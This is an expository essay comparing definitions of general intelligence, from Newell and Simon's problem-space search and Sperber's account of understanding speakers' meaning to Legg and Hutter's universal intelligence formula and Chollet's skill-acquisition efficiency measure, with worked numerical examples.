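# Definitions of general intelligence: solving novel problems versus understanding what speakers mean

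## Two ideas of what it is to be intelligent

General intelligence is the ability that lets one mind do well at many kinds of task. Someone who can learn to cook, keep accounts, read a map and talk a child out of a tantrum has it, but a pocket calculator does not, because it can only do arithmetic, even though it does that better than any person. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what this ability is, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since joined the debate.

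One tradition defines general intelligence as the capacity to solve problems one has not met before. Its model of an intelligent being is someone alone with a puzzle of an unfamiliar kind, who tries something, sees why it fails, and tries something else until she solves it. A rival line of thought, with roots in the study of how people use language, starts from cases like that of a man whose wife says "It's late" at a dinner. He fetches the coats because he knows she means "let's go home", although her words mention neither home nor going. Adherents of this view hold that working out what a speaker means is the clearest sign of general intelligence, or its origin, or its core. Few of them have written this down as a definition, so it matters which of those claims a given author makes.

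### The puzzle and the hint

A novel problem is a task for which the solver has no ready method, whether from training, memory or instinct. Novelty therefore depends on the solver, so long division is a novel problem for a child of eight but not for her teacher. Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, which is reasoning with unfamiliar material, and crystallised intelligence, which is the use of stored knowledge. A vocabulary test draws mostly on stored knowledge, while a test of completing unfamiliar patterns draws mostly on fluid reasoning. In AI research, the survey *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) matches crystallised abilities to the idea of intelligence as a collection of task-specific skills, and fluid abilities to the idea of it as a general ability to learn. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency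 with which a system acquires new skills, which puts him firmly on the fluid side.

General intelligence comes in degrees and doesn't require a mind that can do everything. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs. Yet their ability to learn and solve new problems is far more general than that of Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine.

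The terms for what the husband did come from pragmatics, the study of how listeners use words and context to work out what a speaker means. Linguists distinguish sentence meaning, which the rules of the language fix, from speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to convey on a particular occasion. In *How do we communicate?* (1995), the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber illustrates the difference by asking the reader to imagine overhearing a stranger at an airport say "it's late" to her companion. Anyone with a little English knows what the sentence means, but the eavesdropper cannot tell whether the woman is talking about a plane, a letter, the spring or her own life. Her companion seems to understand her at once.

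An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener has to infer. For example, a wife who is visiting someone with her husband might tell him "It's late" to convey "Let's go home." The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Understanding verbal understanding* (1994), Sperber goes further, arguing that words never fully encode even the explicit part of a message. On his account, the listener needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people, to fill in the rest. The husband has to think about what his wife wants him to believe. If he knew English perfectly but had no theory of mind, he would learn that it was late but might not realize that she wanted to leave.

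### Adapting or understanding

People who disagree about intelligence may mean different things by the word. In "Two Concepts of Intelligence", an essay for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer observed that people trained in different places interpret it differently, some as "adapting to new situations" and others as "understanding". Two such people could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

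In a companion piece, *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, Meyer (2026) argues against critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who accepts that AI can be clever but denies that it has the insight behind real intelligence. Meyer asked several chatbots to translate a sentence meaning "he sees her" into English and then explain why the last word is "her" and not "she". He thinks their explanations were better than many native speakers could give. He concludes that anyone who still denies that AI understands language should propose an experiment at which people succeed and the machines fail. This is a fair demand, but it leaves open what the experiment should test, and the two concepts of intelligence suggest different experiments.

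The split that Meyer describes is visible in the best-known collection of definitions, Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which contains some seventy. Of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, twelve use the word "understand" or "comprehend" in some form. None of the thirty-five from psychologists or the eighteen from AI researchers does. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence in 1937 as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined it as the ability to solve hard ones. Merriam-Webster's entry includes both ideas: "to learn or understand or to deal with new or trying situations". Legg and Hutter did not sample systematically, so the counts are only a rough guide, but the gap between lay and professional usage is wide.

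The dictionaries don't support the husband's side, though. In them, "understanding" mostly means understanding ideas, facts and principles, which a person could do alone on an island. Only two of the seventy-odd definitions mention language, and none mentions working out what another person means. The view that starts from the husband is narrower than the dictionary's "understanding" and much bolder. Sperber finds it telling that the one word "understanding" covers both intelligence and comprehension. That may be a clue to how people have long thought, but the view needs better support than a word with two meanings.

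The field has no accepted definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter said so in 2007, and proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They thought this already included understanding implicitly, since understanding helps an agent to succeed. Someone who thinks understanding is central to intelligence will object that this reduces it to a means. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six leading candidates and finds that none is widely accepted. The six are scores on IQ tests, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, efficient learning and accurate prediction, and do not include understanding speakers.

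Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap concluded that his colleagues, who offered rival definitions, were trying to define two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. He held that no broader concept covered both. If "intelligence" is like "probability", the puzzle-solver and the husband may exemplify two different concepts, which would leave no disagreement to settle.

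The two accounts of intelligence probably do compete, at least to the extent that both sides are usually trying to explain the same fact, that human beings do well at such a wide range of things.

### What a definition is for

Some of the disagreement comes from using one definition for several purposes. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher proposes to use it. Wang judges working definitions by Carnap's four standards: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. These standards can conflict, and Wang accepts that each researcher has to decide how much weight to give each one. That decision should depend on the definition's purpose.

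One purpose of defining intelligence is to measure it. Anyone who wants to rank people, animals or machines needs an exact definition above all, and may accept one that departs from ordinary usage. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave up ordinary usage entirely in 1923, when he defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, recounts that he called this definition narrow, but the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests. The need for exactness also counts against vague words. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for using "understand", which scientists have not managed to define either.

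A second purpose is explanation: to say what it is about human beings that accounts for science, law, farming and the rest. Here a score is of little help. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the difference between scoring and explaining into symbols. Let $f_M(t)$ be how well a model $M$ does on a task $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $Q$ be the distribution from which the tasks come. The model's generality is then its average performance:

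$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

A "realist" about intelligence adds a hidden property of the model, $I(M)$, and for each task a function $g_t$ that turns the property into a performance:

$$E_R(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[g_t(I(M))]$$

The two averages can be equal, but the realist also makes a claim about why the model does well. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to drop that claim. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, and argue that the engineer who trains for breadth succeeds without assuming an "athletic intelligence" behind the three games. They also report that language models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, do not always rank higher on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers.

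This argument is persuasive about measurement, at least as a warning against reading too much into one test, but it is less persuasive about explanation. A biologist who asks why humans, and not baboons, built telescopes already knows that humans perform more broadly, and wants to know what $I$ is. The puzzle-solver and the husband represent two answers to that question.

The last purpose is to mark the point at which a machine counts as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets that point at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides general intelligence into ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from test results. By its scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Notes from the Circus, instead defines AGI as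 "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A good deal of money can depend on which definition is used. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide.

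The same machine can count as generally intelligent under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are dated, but the definitions still measure different quantities, which is why the results differed. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observed that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions and still had not arrived by others.

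### Sign, origin, constituent

"Central" is as ambiguous as "intelligence". The claim that understanding speakers, or solving novel problems, is central to general intelligence can have any of three strengths.

The weakest claim is that the ability is a reliable sign of intelligence. A sign need not be part of what it indicates, as a limp is a reliable sign of an injured leg but not part of the injury. According to Sperber, Descartes held that even fools saying foolish things display a form of intelligence that no other animal has, which can be read as a claim about signs. The usual case for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, can be read the same way. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people often take a pass as a sign of intelligence, and that others accept that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent.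 These positions are consistent, because a sign can be reliable for one kind of creature and not for another. Meyer is careful to claim only "very strong signs, not a proof" in current AI.

A claim about how an ability originated is different from a claim about what the ability is. Biologists think that feathers kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but keeping warm is not part of flying. Sperber suggests that our ancestors first became good at reading one another's intentions, then began to reveal their own openly, for instance by mime, and only later evolved a language to do it better. If he is right, mind-reading is the origin of language, but the claim that it is also the origin of *general* intelligence needs separate evidence.

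The strongest claim is that the ability is part of what general intelligence is, so that a mind without it would to that extent be less generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere. Penrose seems to say this of insight. Unlike a claim about origins, this claim can be tested against dissociations, cases in which one ability is intact and another is missing. Musser mentions people who can no longer understand or speak words after brain damage but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Such cases count against the view that language is a necessary part of those abilities, but they have no bearing on whether our ancestors took their first steps towards mathematics through conversation.

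The following sections sort each argument by the strength of claim it can support, because writers on both sides shift between weaker and stronger claims. In the puzzle tradition, for example, a high score on a test of unfamiliar patterns may be an excellent sign of general intelligence in schoolchildren, even if solving such patterns is not part of what makes them intelligent.

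## Intelligence as search and construction

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research who were also psychologists, make the boldest claim in the puzzle tradition. They wrote programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems, and took many of their ideas from records of people thinking aloud over problems. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1975) begin their account of problem solving by observing that people generally treat the ability to solve problems as a prime indicator of intelligence. They then say that, for any system with limited resources, intelligence itself "consists in making wise choices of what to do next".

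### Searching a problem space

A children's puzzle illustrates what they meant. Three men called Large, Medium and Small, who weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes how a nine-year-old girl he calls Cathy got them all across.

On Newell and Simon's theory, Cathy has to get from the story a starting state, moves that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state is the goal. Her states record only which bank each man and the boat are on. Her only kind of move is to sail the boat across with a load it can carry. These define a problem space, which contains every state she could reach from the start by legal moves. Anderson (1993), sketching the same theory for fellow psychologists, calls the state probably its most basic term. Cathy only has to produce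 states one at a time and recognise the goal when she gets there, so she doesn't need to picture the whole space.

Recognising a solution is often far easier than producing one. Any chess player can tell a checkmate, but nobody can simply write down a strategy that forces one from the opening position. So a solver generates candidates and tests them, and the trouble is how many there can be. If each state allows $B$ moves and the solution is $D$ steps away, there are $B^D$ paths to consider. With 10 possible moves and a solution 6 steps deep, that makes

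$$10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

A heuristic is a rule of thumb about which moves are worth trying. One that leaves only 2 moves at each step cuts the number of paths to $2^6 = 64$. But if the rule excludes the right move, the solver can try all 64 paths and find nothing.

Newell and Simon's best-known heuristic is means-ends analysis. It was the central method of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS compares the current state with the goal and looks for a move that would reduce the difference. If something prevents that move, GPS makes removing the obstacle a new goal and applies the same procedure to it.

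VanLehn found that this procedure reproduces what Cathy did. She first sent Medium and Small over together. Large couldn't sail because the boat was on the wrong bank, so getting it back became her new goal. Small brought it back and Large crossed, which left Small stranded. After some hesitation, Cathy had Medium fetch him. A solver that only made moves towards the goal would never allow Medium's trip back, because it takes him away from where he is supposed to end up. Means-ends analysis allows it because the boat has to come back before anyone else can cross.

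The procedure was general in that it didn't depend on rivers or boats. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page on the program, reproduces part of a run in formal logic, where the goal was the expression "(Q or P) and R". During the run, GPS rejected a subgoal because it was no easier than one it already had. Later it reached "(P or Q) and R", compared this with the goal, found a difference in the left-hand part and applied a rule to that part. It stopped because the result was identical to the goal.

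Newell and Simon drew two general hypotheses from twenty years of such programs. The first is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions and carries out processes on those expressions. By general intelligent action they meant action of human scope that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. The second hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They compared their hypotheses to the germ theory of disease and accepted that the evidence might refute them.

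The claim that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence looks less secure now than it did in 1975. Today's language models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numerical weights rather than legible expressions, yet they solve many of the problems Newell and Simon cared about. A defender can stretch "symbol" to cover the weights, but the hypothesis then rules out very little. The point about search holds up better, because the number of paths grows in the same way however a system stores its states.

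### What construction adds

Suppose the solver who faces a million paths can name a state that lies halfway along the solution. She now has two searches of three steps each:

$$10^3 + 10^3 = 2{,}000$$

The whole saving comes from an intermediate goal that she created herself and that the problem didn't mention. She still has 10 moves at every step, and no rule of thumb has excluded any.

The Tower of Hanoi, a favourite puzzle of psychologists, has a subgoal of this kind. Three disks sit on the leftmost of three pegs, stacked from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A player who sees that the largest disk can't move to the rightmost peg until the other two are on the middle peg has found the subgoal. She needs three moves to reach it, one to move the largest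 disk, and three more to put the other two on top of it.

Good subgoals can be hard to find. In the million-path problem, a solver may try up to 2,000 paths before giving up on a bad subgoal, so someone who has to go through 500 subgoals to find one that works may not shorten the search at all. Construction therefore helps only if the solver has some insight into the problem's structure.

Sometimes the solver constructs a new description of the problem. In Newell and Simon's example, a checkerboard has lost two diagonally opposite corners, leaving 62 squares, and the problem is to determine whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. Someone with unlimited patience could try every arrangement. A cleverer person notices that the missing corners are the same colour, so the board has two more squares of one colour than of the other. Since each tile must cover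 one square of each colour, the tiles can't cover the board. Described this way, the problem requires hardly any search. Newell and Simon said they would give a program high marks for intelligence if it found this argument, but admitted they didn't know how a program would do so. They suggested that it might search among possible descriptions, but called the subject largely unexplored.

Psychologists had seen the same thing in "insight problems". VanLehn describes one in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using materials that include a box of tacks. Most of the difficulty disappears once they stop thinking of the box as a container and see that they can tack it to the wall as a shelf. Choosing more carefully among the moves they have already thought of won't help if none of those moves uses the box.

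More recent writers on general intelligence emphasize construction and breadth. In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin loosely describe AGI as AI that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Other definitions start from a comparison with animals. Beavers build dams by instinct, but people build dams, bridges and telescopes without an instinct for any of them, and some researchers use "general intelligence" simply as a name for whatever makes that possible. This definition has the advantage of not assuming a theory, and it leaves search and construction as one candidate explanation.

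Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI-risk researchers who wrote If Anyone Builds It, point out that people fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although their ancestors rarely faced a harder engineering task than making a spear. They recommend judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual errands, but Beth can drive somewhere new, avoid the rush hour or even plan the streets of another town. Beth's map is a construction in this section's sense because it makes a whole family of later problems easier. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

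Some writers on AI risk defend a stronger view, that general intelligence is the capacity to acquire a new concept and plan with it immediately. Someone who has never come across noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can hear the rules, work out that the centre square is valuable, and beat an opponent who moves at random, without a practice game. On this view, other animals mostly have to learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time, by trying it. Both sides can agree that having the right concept makes problems easier, but critics reply that animals form abstractions too, and that people have better ones mainly because language and culture have let them accumulate. If the critics are right, much of what looks like an individual's ability to construct concepts is inherited from other people.

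### Why effort counts

Newell and Simon would not call a solver intelligent for reaching the answer by trying all million paths. In their view, something is a problem because it would take a great deal of search if one did not apply intelligence to it. A competent pupil solves $AX + B = CX + D$ without a wrong turn. Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches of play, whereas the programs of the 1970s sometimes searched a million.

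A grandmaster needs to search less partly because she recognises positions. Newell and Simon estimated that a master may have to store around 50,000 patterns. To the extent that she recognises a position, it isn't a novel problem for her, and her skill is closer to crystallised than to fluid intelligence. She relies more on search when her knowledge doesn't cover the position.

They also thought, wrongly, that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million positions a second. This doesn't refute their definition, which implies that Deep Blue made up for its lack of selectivity with effort. But the definition gives Deep Blue less than full credit for its win. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at achieving goals, so under their definition Deep Blue gets full credit however it won. Formal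 measures of intelligence differ on whether the method should matter.

Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, view intelligence as a tool for finding the best available solutions quickly and with few resources. They define it as the ability to acquire skills, where a skill is any assumption about a problem that narrows and steers the search. In their example, a newborn child given the task of getting to an airport would almost certainly fail if she searched among all the things she could do. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can build the journey from skills she already has, and it no longer matters how long each one took to learn. They treat understanding and using language as one complex skill among others, roughly as the puzzle tradition has always done.

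Subgoals reduce search, but a solver must remember what each one was for. The best evidence that this memory demand matters in people comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning. Each item is a grid of figures with the last one missing, and the figures change along the rows and columns according to rules the test-taker must discover. For *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell recorded the eye movements and spoken comments of college students taking the test. The students compared neighbouring figures, found one regularity, and then went back to look for the next.

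Carpenter, Just and Shell then wrote two programs that worked in the same way. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student in their sample and BETTERAVEN like the best. BETTERAVEN could detect more abstract relations between figures and kept better track of its goals. Only the first of these advantages looks like a gain in construction. To test the role of goal tracking, they gave students the Tower of Hanoi, which has no patterns to complete but requires players to hold subgoals within subgoals. Errors on the two tests correlated at about 0.77, which is very high for tasks that look so different.

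This is good evidence about why some students do better than others on the test, but weaker evidence about how anyone comes to understand such an item. The researchers had already decided what was relevant when they gave both programs descriptions of the figures and the kinds of rule to look for.

### Who frames the problem?

Critics of Newell and Simon think that this is true of the whole approach. Terry Winograd, who had written a language-understanding program around 1970, and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that search can't begin until someone has defined the space to search by settling what counts as a state, a move and a success. They thought the essence of intelligence is acting well when nobody has defined the problem. People do this by relying on a background of shared practices and concerns, which they could never spell out completely because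 any attempt would rely on more background. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been raising a related objection since the 1960s. He thought programs like GPS seemed intelligent because their programmers had already separated what was essential to a problem from what was not.

Readers need the background to understand even simple sentences. Winograd (1973) gave the example of Sam and Bill, who want to take the girls to the movies "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill, relying on their knowledge of who usually pays on such an outing. Grammar and word meanings aren't enough to settle it, and a reader with different customs might understand the sentence differently.

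VanLehn also reports that a sixty-year-old man heard the river puzzle and immediately answered that it would take two trips, since there were 400 pounds of men and the boat held 200. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back after the first trip, he supposed that there must be a system of ropes, which nothing in the story ruled out. He had built a different problem space from Cathy's out of the same words, and he solved the problem as he understood it.

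Simon had an answer before Winograd and Flores wrote. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he argued that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems is vague and shifting, and that there was no reason to think AI needed some unknown kind of technique to cross it. He and the psychologist John Hayes then set out to show that a machine could frame a problem. Their program, UNDERSTAND, read a puzzle in English and produced a problem space that a solver like GPS could search. They discussed it in a chapter of *Conference Proceedings from the Tenth Annual Carnegie Cognition Symposium*, edited by Klahr (1976).

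One of its puzzles concerned three monsters of different sizes, each holding a crystal globe of the wrong size. They want to pass the globes around until each has one that matches its own size, but monster etiquette restricts which globes they may pass. UNDERSTAND first analysed the grammar of the text. It then identified the objects (monsters and globes) and the relations between them, such as holding, and set up a structure to record who held what. Next it looked for an expression describing a change in those relations and found the passing of globes. It matched this to MOVE, a general operation that Simon and Hayes had built in, and worked out how MOVE should change the record.

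The program did all this using only some grammar and a few basic operations. It had no information about what a monster was and would have worked equally well with nonsense nouns. The people who did best on the puzzle also set the story aside. Two who failed had taken it seriously. One worried about the physics of energy levels, and the other suggested that the monsters agree on a different standard of size, a reasonable point about etiquette that did not help solve the puzzle.

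UNDERSTAND refutes the claim that only a person can turn a description into a problem space. It is much weaker evidence against Winograd and Flores's main point, because Simon and Hayes had chosen puzzles that require almost no background. They acknowledged that such puzzles may be unusual in how little stored knowledge they require. In Klahr's volume, the psychologist Allan Collins commented that most of life's problems are ill structured. He suggested that people who can't follow the instructions on a soup can may lack knowledge of cooking, and that understanding a traffic ticket requires knowing a little law.

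Simon and Hayes had an account of such cases too. They argued that a professional composer asked for a fugue may find the task fairly routine because the request calls up a large store of methods and standards from memory. They thought background was simply knowledge, and that with more of it the same machinery could handle messier problems. Winograd and Flores denied that anyone could turn background into such a store. This was their main disagreement, and a program that could manage without background could not settle it.

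Simon and Hayes have a stronger case against the idea that framing must be complete before search begins. In another of their studies, which VanLehn recounts, a man worked on a puzzle about a Himalayan tea ceremony in which guests ask, "may I perform this onerous task for you?" He took this to mean doing someone a favour while the task remained theirs. Then he noticed that the puzzle required the tasks to change hands, which was impossible on his reading. Because he could not find a route to the goal, he went back to the sentence and corrected his framing of the puzzle, now taking the question to mean that the guest takes the task over.

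His correction relied on the assumption that the puzzle's author meant it to have a solution. UNDERSTAND did not rely on this assumption. People working on the monster puzzle could also ask the experimenter whether a monster could hold two globes, or pass one to a monster other than its neighbour. The program tested only whether it had formulated some problem, and Simon and Hayes acknowledged that this might not be the problem the text was meant to describe.

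## Measuring intelligence by performance on new tasks

Simon and Hayes's volunteers could ask the experimenter what the monsters might do with their globes, but a test for every kind of agent can't rely on questions and answers. Legg and Hutter (2007) faced this problem in *Universal Intelligence* when they turned their verbal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. The agent has to find out what its goal is. A person can be told, but a dog or a cat would understand little of an explanation. So Legg and Hutter replaced instructions with a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, much as a trainer uses treats. This removed language from the definition and put animals, people and machines on one scale.

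### Adding up rewards

In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess 1, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

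Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

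The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already assume it. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and makes the next number 58.

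Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 3 and 10. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the simple one and 0 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1:

$$\Upsilon(A) = 2^{-3} \times 1 + 2^{-10} \times 0 = 0.125$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 2^{-3} \times 0.5 + 2^{-10} \times 1 \approx 0.063$$

B collects more reward in total, yet A scores about twice as high. B's perfect result in the complex environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. Simple environments dominate the full measure in the same way. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a complexity of 100 or less.

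Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's scale because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. They note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. They also suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

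AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot be used directly as a test. Legg and Hutter suggested that testers could generate environments at random and run the agent in each, and Legg and Veness tried to make a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) still criticizes the original for not specifying a concrete family of tasks with an explicit measure of difficulty, and proposes one in which difficulty depends on which rules the tester holds back from training. *From AGI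 to ASI* (2026) still uses the scale, treating AGI and superintelligence as regions along it and AIXI as the endpoint.

### Counting what the skill cost

Newell and Simon gave no credit for reaching an answer by brute effort, but Legg and Hutter do. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would even count a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, provided it worked across a wide range of environments. Their measure favours fast learners, because an agent collects less reward while it is still learning which actions are rewarded. But the score does not depend on whether the agent learned what it knows or started with it.

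For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, it makes all the difference. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. We take a strong chess player to be intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't draw the same conclusion about a machine if its makers supplied the chess. Chollet therefore measures how much new skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it has been through. Without most of its subscripts, his formula is

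$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

In the formula, $I$ is the system's intelligence and $T$ is a task. The formula averages over a scope, which is a set of tasks that the system can learn and that the tester considers worth learning. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester puts on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, or course of training. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required level and weights each by its probability $p(C)$, so a system scores lower if it succeeds only after some curricula.

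The fraction carries the main idea, and Chollet defines all three of its parts by comparing lengths of programs:

- $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution still missing when one already has the system as it was at the start and the shortest program that handles the training cases. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)
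- $P$, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- $E$, the experience, is the relevant information that reached the system in training and was new to it, again relative to the length of the solution.

Suppose two programs learn a card game and reach the same standard. The game is the only task, and $\omega_T$, $\theta_T$ and $p(C)$ are all 1. Both programs face a difficulty of 0.8 and start with priors of 0.1. One needs 20 practice games and the other 180, and each game adds 0.005 to a program's experience. Their experience is then 0.1 and 0.9, and they score

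$$\frac{0.8}{0.1 + 0.1} = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.8$$

The quick learner scores five times as high, although the two play equally well. Suppose a developer builds 90% of the solution into a third program. Its priors are 0.9, and its difficulty is at most 0.1 because only a tenth of the solution is missing. Even with no practice, its score would be at most $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. Built-in knowledge lowers the score by both reducing the difficulty in the numerator and increasing the priors in the denominator.

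Chollet is also warier of simplicity than Legg and Hutter. In one of his examples, a program learns from two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if positive". That rule fails when a point at −0.1 turns out to be true, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. He concludes that the shortest summary of past data may leave out information needed in new situations. One hand-picked point can't refute a principle that only has to work on average, but it shows why compressing past experience can conflict with preparing for new situations.

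The formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet mentions that others may want to include computation, time, energy and risk, but under the current definition a system that tried a million candidate programs before each answer would not score any lower for it. So neither formula measures what Newell and Simon meant by choosing wisely what to do next.

Chollet wants a definition that is useful for research, and he designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles to go with his. He says it isn't the "one true" definition and doesn't expect wide agreement. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. In his view, a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and the only range we can meaningfully assess now is the human one. To compare two systems fairly, a tester should choose tasks that both can learn, set the same skill level for both, make sure they start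 with similar knowledge, and see which needs less experience to reach it.

### Where the other people went

Neither formula has a term for language or for other minds. In Legg and Hutter's formula, another person can appear only as part of an environment. For example, one could write the dinner party as an environment in which a voice says "It's late" and the agent earns a reward for fetching the coats. Legg and Hutter reply similarly to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a system could seem intelligent without understanding anything. They say that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, then $\Upsilon$ already measures it, and if it has no measurable effect, it is of no practical concern.

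This is a good reply, but the weights weaken it. A program that simulated a wife with plans for the evening would presumably be very long, and even at 1,000 bits, the dinner would have a weight of about $10^{-301}$. An agent could misunderstand everyone it met and hardly lower its score. A defender might answer that a short program for the laws of physics could generate dinner parties along with everything else, though picking out this one would take many more bits. But the weights discount medicine and law just as heavily.

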